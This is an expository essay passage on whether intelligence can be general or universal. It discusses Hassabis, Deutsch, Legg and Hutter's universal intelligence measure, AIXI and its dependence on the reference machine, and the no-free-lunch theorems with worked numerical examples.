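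Hassabis reasons from protein folding. A typical protein could take roughly 10^300 different shapes, and checking them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold in milliseconds, so they can't be trying every shape. The forces between their atoms must guide them towards their final shape. A program that learns how this guidance works needs to check only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment, then predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins.

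Hassabis expects much of nature to be like this. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, a 2025 interview, he speaks of "survival of the stablest". Weather has worn mountains into shapes that last, and planets have settled into stable orbits. Anything that has been through such a process has some structure for a learner to find. He allows that splitting a very large number into its prime factors may be an exception, unless the numbers have a pattern that nobody has found. He also thinks chaotic systems, in which a tiny change at the start leads to a completely different outcome, could be difficult to model.

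The conjecture is a better answer to LeCun's counting argument than anything in the post. If nature mostly produces functions with some structure, a learner loses little by missing the patternless ones that make up nearly all of LeCun's total. Even LeCun's gas example is less of a problem than it seems, because the motion of gas molecules is chaotic and Hassabis leaves chaotic systems as an open question.

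The conjecture's weak point is that Hassabis does not define "pattern". When a learning system fails, he could always say there was no pattern to learn. To test the conjecture, someone would have to specify in advance which features of nature count as patterns.

AlphaFold is also an awkward example for showing that brains are general. Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence was an open problem for 50 years, and no biologist learned to do it reliably by eye. So a machine can learn this natural pattern, but people, as far as anyone knows, can't learn it unaided. Yampolskiy uses examples like this to argue that human intelligence isn't general. Hassabis also describes AlphaFold as specialized for protein folding, and his team built facts about physics and evolution into its design.

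Hassabis can answer that people built AlphaFold. In the *Daedalus* interview he says that the brain can learn almost anything, "especially as we are able to design and build tools". Whether human intelligence is general may depend on whether tools count as part of it. If they do, LeCun's scrambled optic nerve is not much of an obstacle either. Engineers could record the signals, use a program to work out the original arrangement, and show the patient the restored picture by some other route. The patient would know what was in front of the device, although the visual cortex would have learned nothing new.

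### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, counts the tools people use and goes further than Hassabis, who usually allows for some exceptions. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained, without exception. He thinks that other animals lack this ability altogether and that no alien or machine could have a better version of it.

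Deutsch starts from the idea that thinking is a form of computation. If one Turing-complete computer can run any other's programs, the same should hold for minds. An alien scientist might think faster than a human and remember more, but people can make up the difference with paper, computers and longer study. Humans could then eventually understand any explanation that the alien could.

The main objection is that a person can run a program without understanding what it does. Suppose the alien's thoughts about physics were written out as a program, and a person worked through it by hand for a million years. The person would produce the alien's conclusions without necessarily understanding any of them, just as someone can follow a chess program's instructions without seeing why a move is good. Deutsch's argument shows that people could reproduce the alien's reasoning, but not that they could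 understand it or have thought of it themselves.

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Colin McGinn give a reason to expect limits on what people can understand. Chomsky points out that a rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers. The human brain also evolved, and its structure may put some ideas out of reach in the same way. Deutsch would answer that people, unlike rats, create explanations, and that this ability has no upper limit once a species has it. But he also says that nobody yet knows how the brain creates explanations, and without knowing that, it is hard to prove that the brain can reach every explanation.

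Deutsch can fairly ask for an example of something whose explanation people cannot understand, and nobody has produced one. The lack of an example is weak evidence for his view, because anyone who could describe such an explanation well enough to prove the point would probably have understood it.

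## Universal intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They compared ten definitions of human intelligence and found that they shared the ideas that an intelligent individual has goals, acts in surroundings it does not fully know, and learns from the results. They summed this up as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part of the phrase mathematically.

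### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. At each step the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent then chooses its next action. Its only goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Nobody tells it the rules, so it has to work out what earns reward, as a dog does when its owner trains it with treats.

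One of Legg and Hutter's example environments is a game in which someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps track of the results will learn to guess zero or two. Chess, a maze or a school exam can take the same form.

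The agent's score in an environment is its expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which this total can't exceed 1, so rewards have to shrink over time, and slow learners miss the larger early ones. In one of their examples, the available reward halves at every step, so an agent that needs ten steps to find the right behaviour misses more than 99.9% of the total.

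### The formula

Universal intelligence combines the scores from all environments into one number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π (pi) is the agent and μ (mu) is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Σ means "add up over all computable environments", and the result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence. An environment may involve chance, as the coin game does, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.

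The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. It halves with each extra bit of complexity, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024. The weights have to decline somehow, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would add up to infinity, but that doesn't explain why simpler environments should get more weight.

Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, but its fifth is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. Legg and Hutter consider this preference part of intelligence, so they chose weights that let an agent with it do well on average. These weights are also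 their reply to the no-free-lunch theorems, which assume equal weights.

A sensible choice can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. The player gets the note only by answering "Yes". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will be saying "Yes" every time, but the thirteenth "Yes" gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive.

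*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The argument from simplicity is somewhat circular, since an agent that expects simplicity scores well partly because Legg and Hutter gave simple environments most of the weight. Whether real environments also tend to be simple is an empirical question, and Hassabis's natural-patterns conjecture, if true, would be one reason to think they do.

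### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. Real environments would need longer programs, but the arithmetic would be the same.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Third | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

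Agent A scores 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/8 + 0 = 0.275. Agent B scores 0.1 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.038. B's perfect score in the most complicated environment adds less than 0.001 to its total.

Agent B resembles Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low because it can do nothing except play chess. They compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions. Nine times out of ten it repeats whatever has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. This learner would be hopeless at chess but would learn simple patterns in a great many environments, so it scores higher than Deep Blue.

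LeCun's chess example therefore matters little on this measure, because chess is only one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many. A person's score depends far more on how well they perform in simpler ones.

The numbers also depend on the programming language that defines complexity, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the chess program would be very short. Suppose in another language the three environments have complexities of 3, 4 and 1 bits. Their weights become 1/8, 1/16 and 1/2. Agent A now scores about 0.14 and agent B about 0.52, so the ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

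The limit on how much switching languages can change Kolmogorov complexity does not prevent this. A change of nine bits is trivial for a string of a million bits, but in the example it makes the third environment's weight 512 times larger. The limit can also be much higher than nine bits. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) puts it at the length of an interpreter, a program that lets one language run another's programs, and an interpreter of only 1,000 bits would allow weights to change by a factor of about 10^301.

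### AIXI

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. Hutter described it in 2000, several years before he and Legg published their measure, which they derived from his work on AIXI.

AIXI starts with a list of every computable environment and treats each one's weight as the probability of being in it. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then considers every action it could take and everything that could happen afterwards, averages the rewards over all the environments that are still possible, and picks the action with the highest average. In the coin game, it would begin by considering fair coins and every computable kind of bias. After a long run of double heads, it would conclude that the coins are biased towards heads and guess two.

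AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because the expected reward for trying something new is already higher if it is likely to reveal a way to earn more later. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the best possible policy for the weighted mixture of all environments. Universal intelligence is the expected reward in that mixture, so no agent can score higher than AIXI. This doesn't make AIXI the best agent in each environment separately, and it too would probably get shot in the game with the $10 notes.

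No computer could run AIXI, however fast it was. To know that a program is the shortest description of an environment, one has to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore uncomputable. AIXI's probabilities and the formula's weights both depend on it, so neither AIXI nor an agent's exact universal intelligence is computable. Even if the complexities were known, working through all the possible futures would be infeasible.

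Researchers can only approximate the measure. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable", which means that estimates can approach the true value, but no one can be certain they have reached it. Legg and Hutter had proposed generating random programs, treating them as environments, and testing agents on this sample. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. That makes the total easy to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, and Legg and Hutter had wanted to avoid such choices.

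AIXI's uncomputability gives some support to Hassabis's distinction. A system that is general in his sense could not be AIXI, because no amount of time and memory lets a Turing machine compute something uncomputable. If "universal intelligence" means the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, even a general system with unlimited resources would fall short of it.

The difference in score could be very small, though. A computer could store AIXI's choices for the first million steps in a table and act arbitrarily after that. Since rewards dwindle, a long enough table would bring its score as close to AIXI's as desired. No single program could work out the entries for every such table, but each table is finite, so an agent that uses one is computable.

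### The choice of reference language

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the language could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the languages were simple. Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a badly chosen language can make AIXI behave stupidly, and they called the intelligence score "entirely subjective".

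Their main example is a language that makes AIXI dogmatic. For any computable behaviour, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that seems normal as long as the agent keeps to that behaviour, but never rewards it again once it does anything else. Leike and Hutter call the state without reward "hell". In most languages this environment would have a fairly long description and so a small weight. But someone can design a language in which its description is very short, so that AIXI starts out giving it almost all the weight.

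AIXI will then do nothing, as long as doing nothing earns at least a little reward. It never finds out that it is wrong, because the threatening environment and the normal ones produce exactly the same observations while it does nothing. It could test its belief only by acting, which it expects to be ruinous.

The same trick can make AIXI imitate an incompetent agent. Suppose the task is to predict a string of bits, and AIXI expects a bad outcome if it abandons a behaviour that gets only every third bit right. AIXI will then do worse than it would by tossing a coin.

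Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI built with one language can score almost as low as possible when measured with another. They also conclude that for any AIXI there is a language in which it scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1, and that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, comes close to the top score in some language.

The second result has the simplest proof. There is an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1. We can choose a language that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

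### Replies to Leike and Hutter

An obvious objection is that these languages are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural and hope the results will help researchers find a natural one. But "natural" is hard to define here. They recount that Markus Müller tried to define it by how easily universal machines can simulate one another, and showed that his method gives no answer.

Another idea is to accept a language only if a short interpreter can translate between it and an ordinary one, but a rigged language can pass this test. If AIXI is to obey its dogma whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, ordinary programs need only about ten extra bits to run in the rigged language. The interpreter in the other direction is longer, but can still be short if the dogma is simple. Leike and Hutter add that the test only moves the problem, because someone still has to choose the ordinary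 language.

Another defence is that theorists can rely on results that hold for every language. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as the normal practice in the field. It works well for prediction because a forecaster sees the weather whether or not the forecast was right, which limits the damage from a bad starting assumption. But an agent sees only the results of its own actions, and a bad assumption can stop it from ever taking the action that would correct it, so the guarantees for prediction do not carry over to AIXI. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the language, as the worked example shows.

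An agent can escape from a dogma if its designers force it to explore. Leike and Hutter discuss one such agent, BayesExp, whose performance eventually approaches the best possible on average, whatever the language. But it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where even the best possible performance may be very poor. More exploration improves the agent, but the measure still depends on the language as much as before.

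Recent work has not settled which reference machine to use. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that there are many universal machines and simply adopts one as its reference. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers what it calls a partial answer to the search for natural machines. It requires any suitable class of them to exclude those that give environments arbitrary weights, but this requirement does not select a particular machine.

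Legg and Hutter returned to the choice of machine in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The report concedes that the choice may matter in practice and suggests training a system on as much data as possible "from interesting sources". It also mentions limiting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest", either strictly or by giving such tasks more weight. Both proposals would make the score more relevant to people, but would also bring back the human viewpoint that the 2007 definition was meant to remove.

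*Artificiality's First Exam* uses a large language model as the reference machine. These models learn from human writing, so tasks that people often write about would presumably count as simple.

The measure is still useful for some comparisons. Legg and Hutter found that the ranking of their simplest agents did not depend much on the language, as long as it was a natural choice. A person would probably outscore a worm in any language that wasn't designed to favor the worm. In a closer comparison, such as one between a person and a current AI model, the choice of language could decide which scores higher.

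### Human intelligence as a standard

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that did not use people as the standard. An IQ score compares a person with other people, which would make little sense for machines that might be far above or below the human range. They also thought human intelligence tests rest on assumptions that don't hold for computers. A person who does well on an IQ test can probably do many other things too, but a program could do well with nothing except methods for answering common IQ questions.

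Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would do on their measure. They expected a person to spot the pattern in a very simple environment but found it hard to predict what would happen in more complex ones. They described the human brain as "quite specialised" because much of it processes information from the senses, and suggested that a person's score might not be "that high" compared with those of some learning algorithms, though they said it was hard to know without experiments. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, therefore made much the same observation about the brain in 2007 that LeCun makes now, though far more cautiously.

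Goldfeder and colleagues make Legg and Hutter sound more certain than they were. They write that the pair chose the term "universal intelligence" because human intelligence is "far too limited". In the 2007 text, Legg and Hutter are discussing the practice of calling a machine intelligent when it has properties people associate with human intelligence. They say this is reasonable in some cases but "far too limited and anthropocentric" in others. They are criticizing a way of judging machines, and they make no claim in the passage about how much people can do.

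A related test, the C-Test, provides a little evidence. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced it in 1998. It consists of letter series graded by a computable version of Kolmogorov complexity that also takes running time into account. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 because it interleaves two simpler series, one going backwards through the alphabet and the other forwards in steps of two, so the next letter is g. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave reasonable results with people. But it only involves completing patterns, whereas universal intelligence also depends on choosing actions, and letter series are a tiny sample of all environments.

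### Universal intelligence as a scale

Legg and Hutter do not contrast universal intelligence with general intelligence. They write that they aim to measure "a machine's level of general intelligence", and that Deep Blue is too narrow to have any. Genewein and colleagues likewise call the score a "universal measure of general intelligence". Both texts use "universal" to describe the breadth of the measure and "general intelligence" to name what it measures. Treating the two terms as closely related therefore follows Legg and Hutter's usage.

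Some environments give full reward whatever the agent does, so even a rock would score above zero. Goertzel (2023) judges in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that people score far below the maximum but above rocks and worms.

Hassabis may use "universal intelligence" to mean a score near the top of this scale. Genewein and colleagues place human-level AGI, superintelligence and "Universal AI" on one continuum, with AIXI at the far end. If Hassabis was accusing LeCun of demanding something like AIXI, he was right that general intelligence requires much less. But then general and universal intelligence differ in degree, and Hassabis would need to say how high a score counts as general.

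Goldfeder and colleagues reject the 2007 definition as "Not Feasible", because no finite system could be very good at so many tasks. This is a fair objection to universal intelligence as an engineering goal, but less of a problem for a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. Their claim that the definition emphasizes ability over adaptability is misleading. The agent does not know in advance which environment it is in, so it can score well across many of them only by learning quickly.

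The measure also undermines LeCun's counting argument, because he counts all functions equally. Among rules for classifying black-and-white pictures of five by five pixels, he counts the one that picks out the letter T the same as any patternless rule. If the rule for T takes 1,000 bits to describe, the measure gives an environment that tests it a weight of about 2^(−1,000), and one that tests a particular patternless rule a weight of about 2^(−33,554,432). A brain could therefore represent only a negligible fraction of all functions and still handle environments that carry much of the weight.

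Patternless rules are so numerous that together they still have some weight, roughly as much as a single environment in which coin tosses decide the answers. But no learner can predict a coin toss, so these rules do little to distinguish one agent from another.

None of this shows that people would score well. Some environments with short programs are very hard for people. A simple random-number generator takes only a line of code, but few people could work out the rule from the numbers it produces. The measure gives such environments a lot of weight, including many that nobody has any practical reason to care about. LeCun's scrambled optic nerve would get almost no weight, because a random scramble has a long description.

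The amount of computing an agent uses does not affect its score. An agent that thought for a billion years before each move would score the same as one that made identical moves instantly. This is consistent with Hassabis, who allows unlimited time and memory, and LeCun's complaint that brains are inefficient at most computations is irrelevant to the score. But Hassabis also allows unlimited data, whereas the measure takes into account how much experience an agent needs. Two agents that would both eventually master a task can have very different scores if one needs a thousand times as much experience.

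## What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Legg and Hutter chose weights that favour simple environments. If every possible problem counted equally instead, no learning method would be better than any other. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute proved this for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search in 1997. Both sides cite these no-free-lunch theorems. Hassabis uses them to explain why practical systems must specialize, while Goldfeder and colleagues use them to argue that no system can be truly general.

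### The theorem for learning

The 1996 theorem is about supervised learning, in which a learner sees examples with the correct answers and then predicts the answers for new cases. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. There are 256 possible rules for sorting these kinds into tasty and not tasty, one for each Boolean function of three bits.

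Suppose a learner has tried six of the eight kinds and disliked them all. Only four of the 256 rules fit these results, because each of the two untried kinds could still be tasty or not. The table shows how accurate two predictions would be under each rule.

| Remaining rule | Unequal weight | Accuracy of predicting "neither is tasty" | Accuracy of predicting "only the eighth is tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
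| Neither is tasty | 0.7 | 100% | 50% |
| Only the eighth is tasty | 0.1 | 50% | 100% |
| Only the seventh is tasty | 0.1 | 50% | 0% |
| Both are tasty | 0.1 | 0% | 50% |
| Average with equal weights | | 50% | 50% |
| Average with the unequal weights | | 80% | 50% |

With equal weights, every prediction averages 50%, including the other two the learner could make. This would be true whatever the first six bowls had tasted like, so learning from experience does no better than guessing, or than predicting the opposite of what experience suggests.

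With the unequal weights, predicting that neither bowl is tasty has an average accuracy of 0.7 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.1 × 0% = 80%. Predicting that both are tasty has an average accuracy of 20%.

Equal weights amount to deciding every unseen answer by tossing a coin, though they may look like a neutral starting point for someone who knows nothing. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that after 1,000 years of blue skies, a learner with this assumption would still think a green sky as likely as a blue one tomorrow. In a 1995 paper that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, Rao and colleagues describe the assumption as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

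The theorem also applies only to cases the learner has not already seen, because a learner that remembered past answers would otherwise beat one that forgot them. It may not hold if some mistakes are worse than others.

A weaker version doesn't depend on weights. For any learner, there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. In a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, if a learner has seen no more than half of the possible inputs, there is a problem on which its expected error rate is at least a quarter and another learner makes no mistakes. The other learner can be a program that gives the same answers whatever data it receives, if those answers happen to be correct for that problem.

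### The theorem for search

In a search problem, the goal is to find the best of many options when trying an option is the only way to learn how good it is. An example is a chemist's search for the best mixture of drugs. Wolpert and Macready showed that all search methods that never try the same option twice do equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of values to the options. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares a method that moves towards better options with one that moves towards worse ones. The two do equally well on average, even when the goal is to find the best option.

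According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all methods tie on a set of problems only if the problems are equally likely and the set includes every shuffled version of each one. Suppose someone is looking for the highest square on a map by checking one square at a time. On a real map, high squares are usually next to other high squares, so it makes sense to go uphill. If the squares were shuffled at random, going uphill would be useless. The theorem applies only if every shuffled map is as likely as the real one.

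Igel and Toussaint conclude that practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) similarly concludes that such theorems hold for functions of real numbers only in a few extreme cases.

### Hassabis's concession

Hassabis is right to conclude from the theorems that a learner has to suit the problems it faces, but the reason isn't that the learner is finite, since the theorem for learning also applies to learners with unlimited time and memory. A learner that has tasted six bowls of oatmeal can't work out how the seventh tastes, however long it thinks, unless it assumes some connection between them.

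With enough data, the learner tries all eight kinds of bowl and has nothing left to predict, so the theorem no longer applies. At least when the number of possible inputs is finite, the theorem is compatible with Hassabis's claim, because the claim allows unlimited data.

Infinite sequences are a harder case for Hassabis. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a result that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program will be wrong every time, but the sequence is computable, so a different program could predict it perfectly. So no single program can learn every computable sequence by observation, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

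Taken literally, then, Hassabis's claim is too strong for a system that learns only by watching. He could reply that such sequences hardly matter, because nobody could construct one to defeat a particular person without a complete simulation of that person's brain. That reply is reasonable, but it narrows his claim from "anything computable" to something closer to "anything computable that a learner is likely to meet".

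### The argument that general AI is infeasible

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI is infeasible if it covers "literally anything computable". They rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which they summarize as the claim that no general-purpose algorithm "works best for every problem".

The weaker version counts against a general system only if such a system must be the best at everything. Neither Hassabis's definition nor Legg and Hutter's measure requires that. AIXI scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure even though other agents beat it in particular environments.

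The theorem favours neither specialists nor general learners. Averaged equally over all problems, a protein-folding program does no better than a general learner, and neither does better than guessing. A specialist has an advantage when the target distribution is narrow, and a learner with broad abilities is better suited to a broad one, but the theorem doesn't specify how broad the target distribution is.

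Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem to predict that a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will be worse at proteins than a specialist. The theorem is about all possible tasks, so it has no bearing on a prediction about two. Better evidence for the prediction comes from research on training one network to do several tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues report that such training can improve performance when the tasks have something in common, and harm it when the tasks compete for the same parts of the network.

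### The argument from finite energy

Goldfeder and colleagues present a second argument as a restatement of the first. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. For example, 1,000 units split evenly would give ten tasks 100 units each, but a million tasks only 0.001 each. A system that concentrates on a few tasks will therefore do better at them.

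The energy argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, so it needs its own defence. It would hold however the tasks were weighted, and the theorem would hold even if energy were unlimited.

The argument works only if each task needs its own share of energy. A child who learns long multiplication can multiply any two whole numbers, without having to divide a lifetime's effort among the infinitely many pairs. But the assumption is correct for patternless functions, which make up nearly all the functions in LeCun's counting argument, because learning one doesn't help with the next. The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether such functions count as tasks.

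The energy argument also assumes that a general system must learn every task, whereas Hassabis claims only that such a system could learn any one of them. It is much stronger against definitions that require a system to be good at everything already.

### Giving simple problems more weight

Lattimore and Hutter replaced the equal weights with ones that favour simple functions. They proved that some learner can then do better than guessing if there are enough possible inputs and the learner has seen all but a fixed number of them. They call this result "extremely weak". Their proof uses a learner that predicts "yes" if every answer so far has been "yes". This learner has a small advantage because the rule "always yes" has such a short description that its weight stays above a fixed minimum however many inputs there are.

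They obtained a more useful result by studying a learner that chooses the simplest rule consistent with its examples. When it has seen only a small fraction of the inputs, its error rate on the rest is at most about

2K / (nθ)

where K is the complexity of the correct rule in bits, n is the number of possible inputs, and θ (theta) is the fraction of them it has seen. Suppose the rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and the learner has seen a tenth of a million inputs. The error rate is then at most about 2%. For a patternless rule of a million bits, the formula gives 2,000%, which guarantees nothing.

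The examples also have to be varied. Lattimore and Hutter consider the 16 strings of four bits and a rule that labels each string with its first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that the label is always 0, and will then get the other eight wrong. Choosing the examples at random usually prevents this. No computer can run their learner exactly, because it would have to calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so they suggest using ordinary compression programs as an approximation.

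*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) applies this reasoning directly to general intelligence. It argues that general intelligence would be "essentially futile" without some structure in the world, and that this futility contradicts experience. On this view, general intelligence is possible because learners don't have to cope with every conceivable world.

Giving simple problems more weight helps less with search than with prediction. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, showed that it lets some search methods do better than others, but that the advantage is limited because of needle-in-a-haystack problems. Suppose one option in a million is good and the rest are equally bad. The problem is simple, since about 20 bits are enough to specify the good option, but finding that option takes about 500,000 tries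 on average, whatever the method. A learner that only had to predict whether each option is good could answer "no" every time and be right about 999,999 of them.

Everitt and colleagues proved that, because of such problems, the average number of tries needed to find the best option still grows in proportion to the number of options. They warn against overinterpreting this, since the proportion could be as small as 2^(−100). For a million options, that would guarantee only that the search takes more than a tiny fraction of one try. The result shows that a problem can be simple to describe and still be very hard to solve, but not that search is hopeless in practice.

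### Evidence that real problems are simple

Weights that favour simplicity are useful only if real problems tend to be simple. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether real problems do tend to be simple and whether neural networks also favour simplicity. Their conclusion is closer to Hassabis's view than to LeCun's.

They first used trained networks to compress the correct answers in several datasets. Randomly chosen answers would be almost impossible to compress. For most of the datasets, which included tables and two standard sets of photographs, the compressed answers took up much less space than the originals.

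They then applied networks designed for images to unrelated problems, such as predicting flight delays and whether people would click on a link. They turned each row of a table into an image, with one pixel per entry. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection, but the networks still predicted well. A mathematical limit based only on the simplicity of what the networks had learned accounted for most of their accuracy.

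The experiment with tables shows that specialized networks have some general ability, but it doesn't show that specialization has no drawbacks. A network can learn something useful from data that doesn't suit it and still do much worse than a network that suits the data. The result is therefore compatible with the Perceiver experiment, in which a convolutional network lost almost half its accuracy on scrambled photographs.

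Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-3, an early large language model, on number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which follow from a short formula. The probability it gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula became more complicated, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human writing, so the researchers also tested untrained copies of a smaller model, GPT-2. These too produced simple sequences of ten symbols far more often than chance predicts. But that test defined a simple sequence as one that repeated a short block, such as 0, 1, 0, 1. This is only one kind of simplicity, so the result is weaker evidence of a general preference for short programs.

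The researchers also considered whether people must choose a suitable model for each problem by hand. Suppose a computer tries 100 million models on 20,000 examples set aside for testing and picks the most accurate. They calculate that, with more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error rate on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the 20,000, though their formula gives a smaller gap of about 2.4 points. The gap stays small because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. The calculation assumes that the new examples come from the same source, and it doesn't guarantee that any of the models is good.

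Another experiment combined a small image network that did well on small collections of photographs with a larger one that did well on a large collection. The combination relied on the small network unless the data favored the larger one, and it did well on both kinds of collection. Goldfeder and colleagues could call this specialization inside a single system, since they allow that a broad system may match specialists if it contains specialized parts. The disagreement is then largely about whether to call the whole system general.

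Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems are "not directly" relevant to building real models. They also acknowledge limits to what simplicity explains. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a fixed amount of computation for each input, so they cannot carry out many simple procedures that would work well.

### Why physical problems might be simple

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) offer an explanation from physics in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* They start from a puzzle much like LeCun's count. An arbitrary rule for recognizing cats in million-pixel pictures would need a separate number for every possible picture, but networks with only millions of adjustable numbers can recognize cats.

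Part of their answer is that the equations of physics usually multiply only two to four quantities together, that things tend to affect only their immediate surroundings, and that the same laws apply at different places and times. Suppose a microphone records air pressure 1,000 times and someone wants a formula for how likely any given recording is. If the formula multiplies no more than two readings together, it needs 501,501 numbers. It needs only 2,000 if each reading is also directly related only to its neighbours, and three if that relation is also the same throughout the recording.

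They add that complicated data often come from a series of simple steps. In one example, about ten numbers describing the universe as a whole lead, through several stages, to a satellite's record of about 10^12 measurements. A network with many layers can reverse such a process one step at a time. This gives Hassabis's natural-patterns conjecture some support from physics.

Lin and colleagues also agree with the result of LeCun's count. They say that neural networks and human brains would both fail on almost all possible functions, but they do not consider this a serious limitation, because nobody cares about those functions.

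Their explanation is incomplete. They concentrate on showing that a small network could represent a function, which is easier than showing that it could learn the function from examples. They also admit that simple processes can produce very messy data when some variables are missing. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that simple physical laws don't by themselves explain how a network recognizes a dog from its pixels. The equations for light and atoms contain no description of a dog, so an explanation must also cover how the network recognizes one.

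### Wolpert's later view

In his 2020 paper, Wolpert describes weighting all problems equally as a tool for comparing methods, and he does not believe that all problems are equally likely. He says that a method's success depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is actually used on. This is close to what both Hassabis and Goldfeder et al. say about target distributions.

But Wolpert thinks it isn't enough for critics to point out that real problems are not equally likely. Unequal weights help a learner only if they favour the right rules. In the oatmeal example, moving the weight of 0.7 from the first rule to the last would cut the accuracy of predicting "neither" from 80% to 20%. Wolpert also proved that, averaged over all possible weightings, every search method again does equally well.

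He makes the same objection to Lattimore and Hutter, saying that they simply assume weights that favour short programs. They do, but they state the assumption openly and defend it with Occam's razor. Goldblum and colleagues go further and provide evidence that real data are simple. But this evidence comes from problems that people have already studied, and applying it to new problems requires assuming that they will resemble the old ones. That assumption is itself drawn from experience, so the reasoning is circular, as the philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century.

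Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has no better justification for his own weights. Treating all problems as equally likely is an assumption too, and so is treating all weightings as equally likely. They see no reason why people who use a learning method should have to disprove either assumption.

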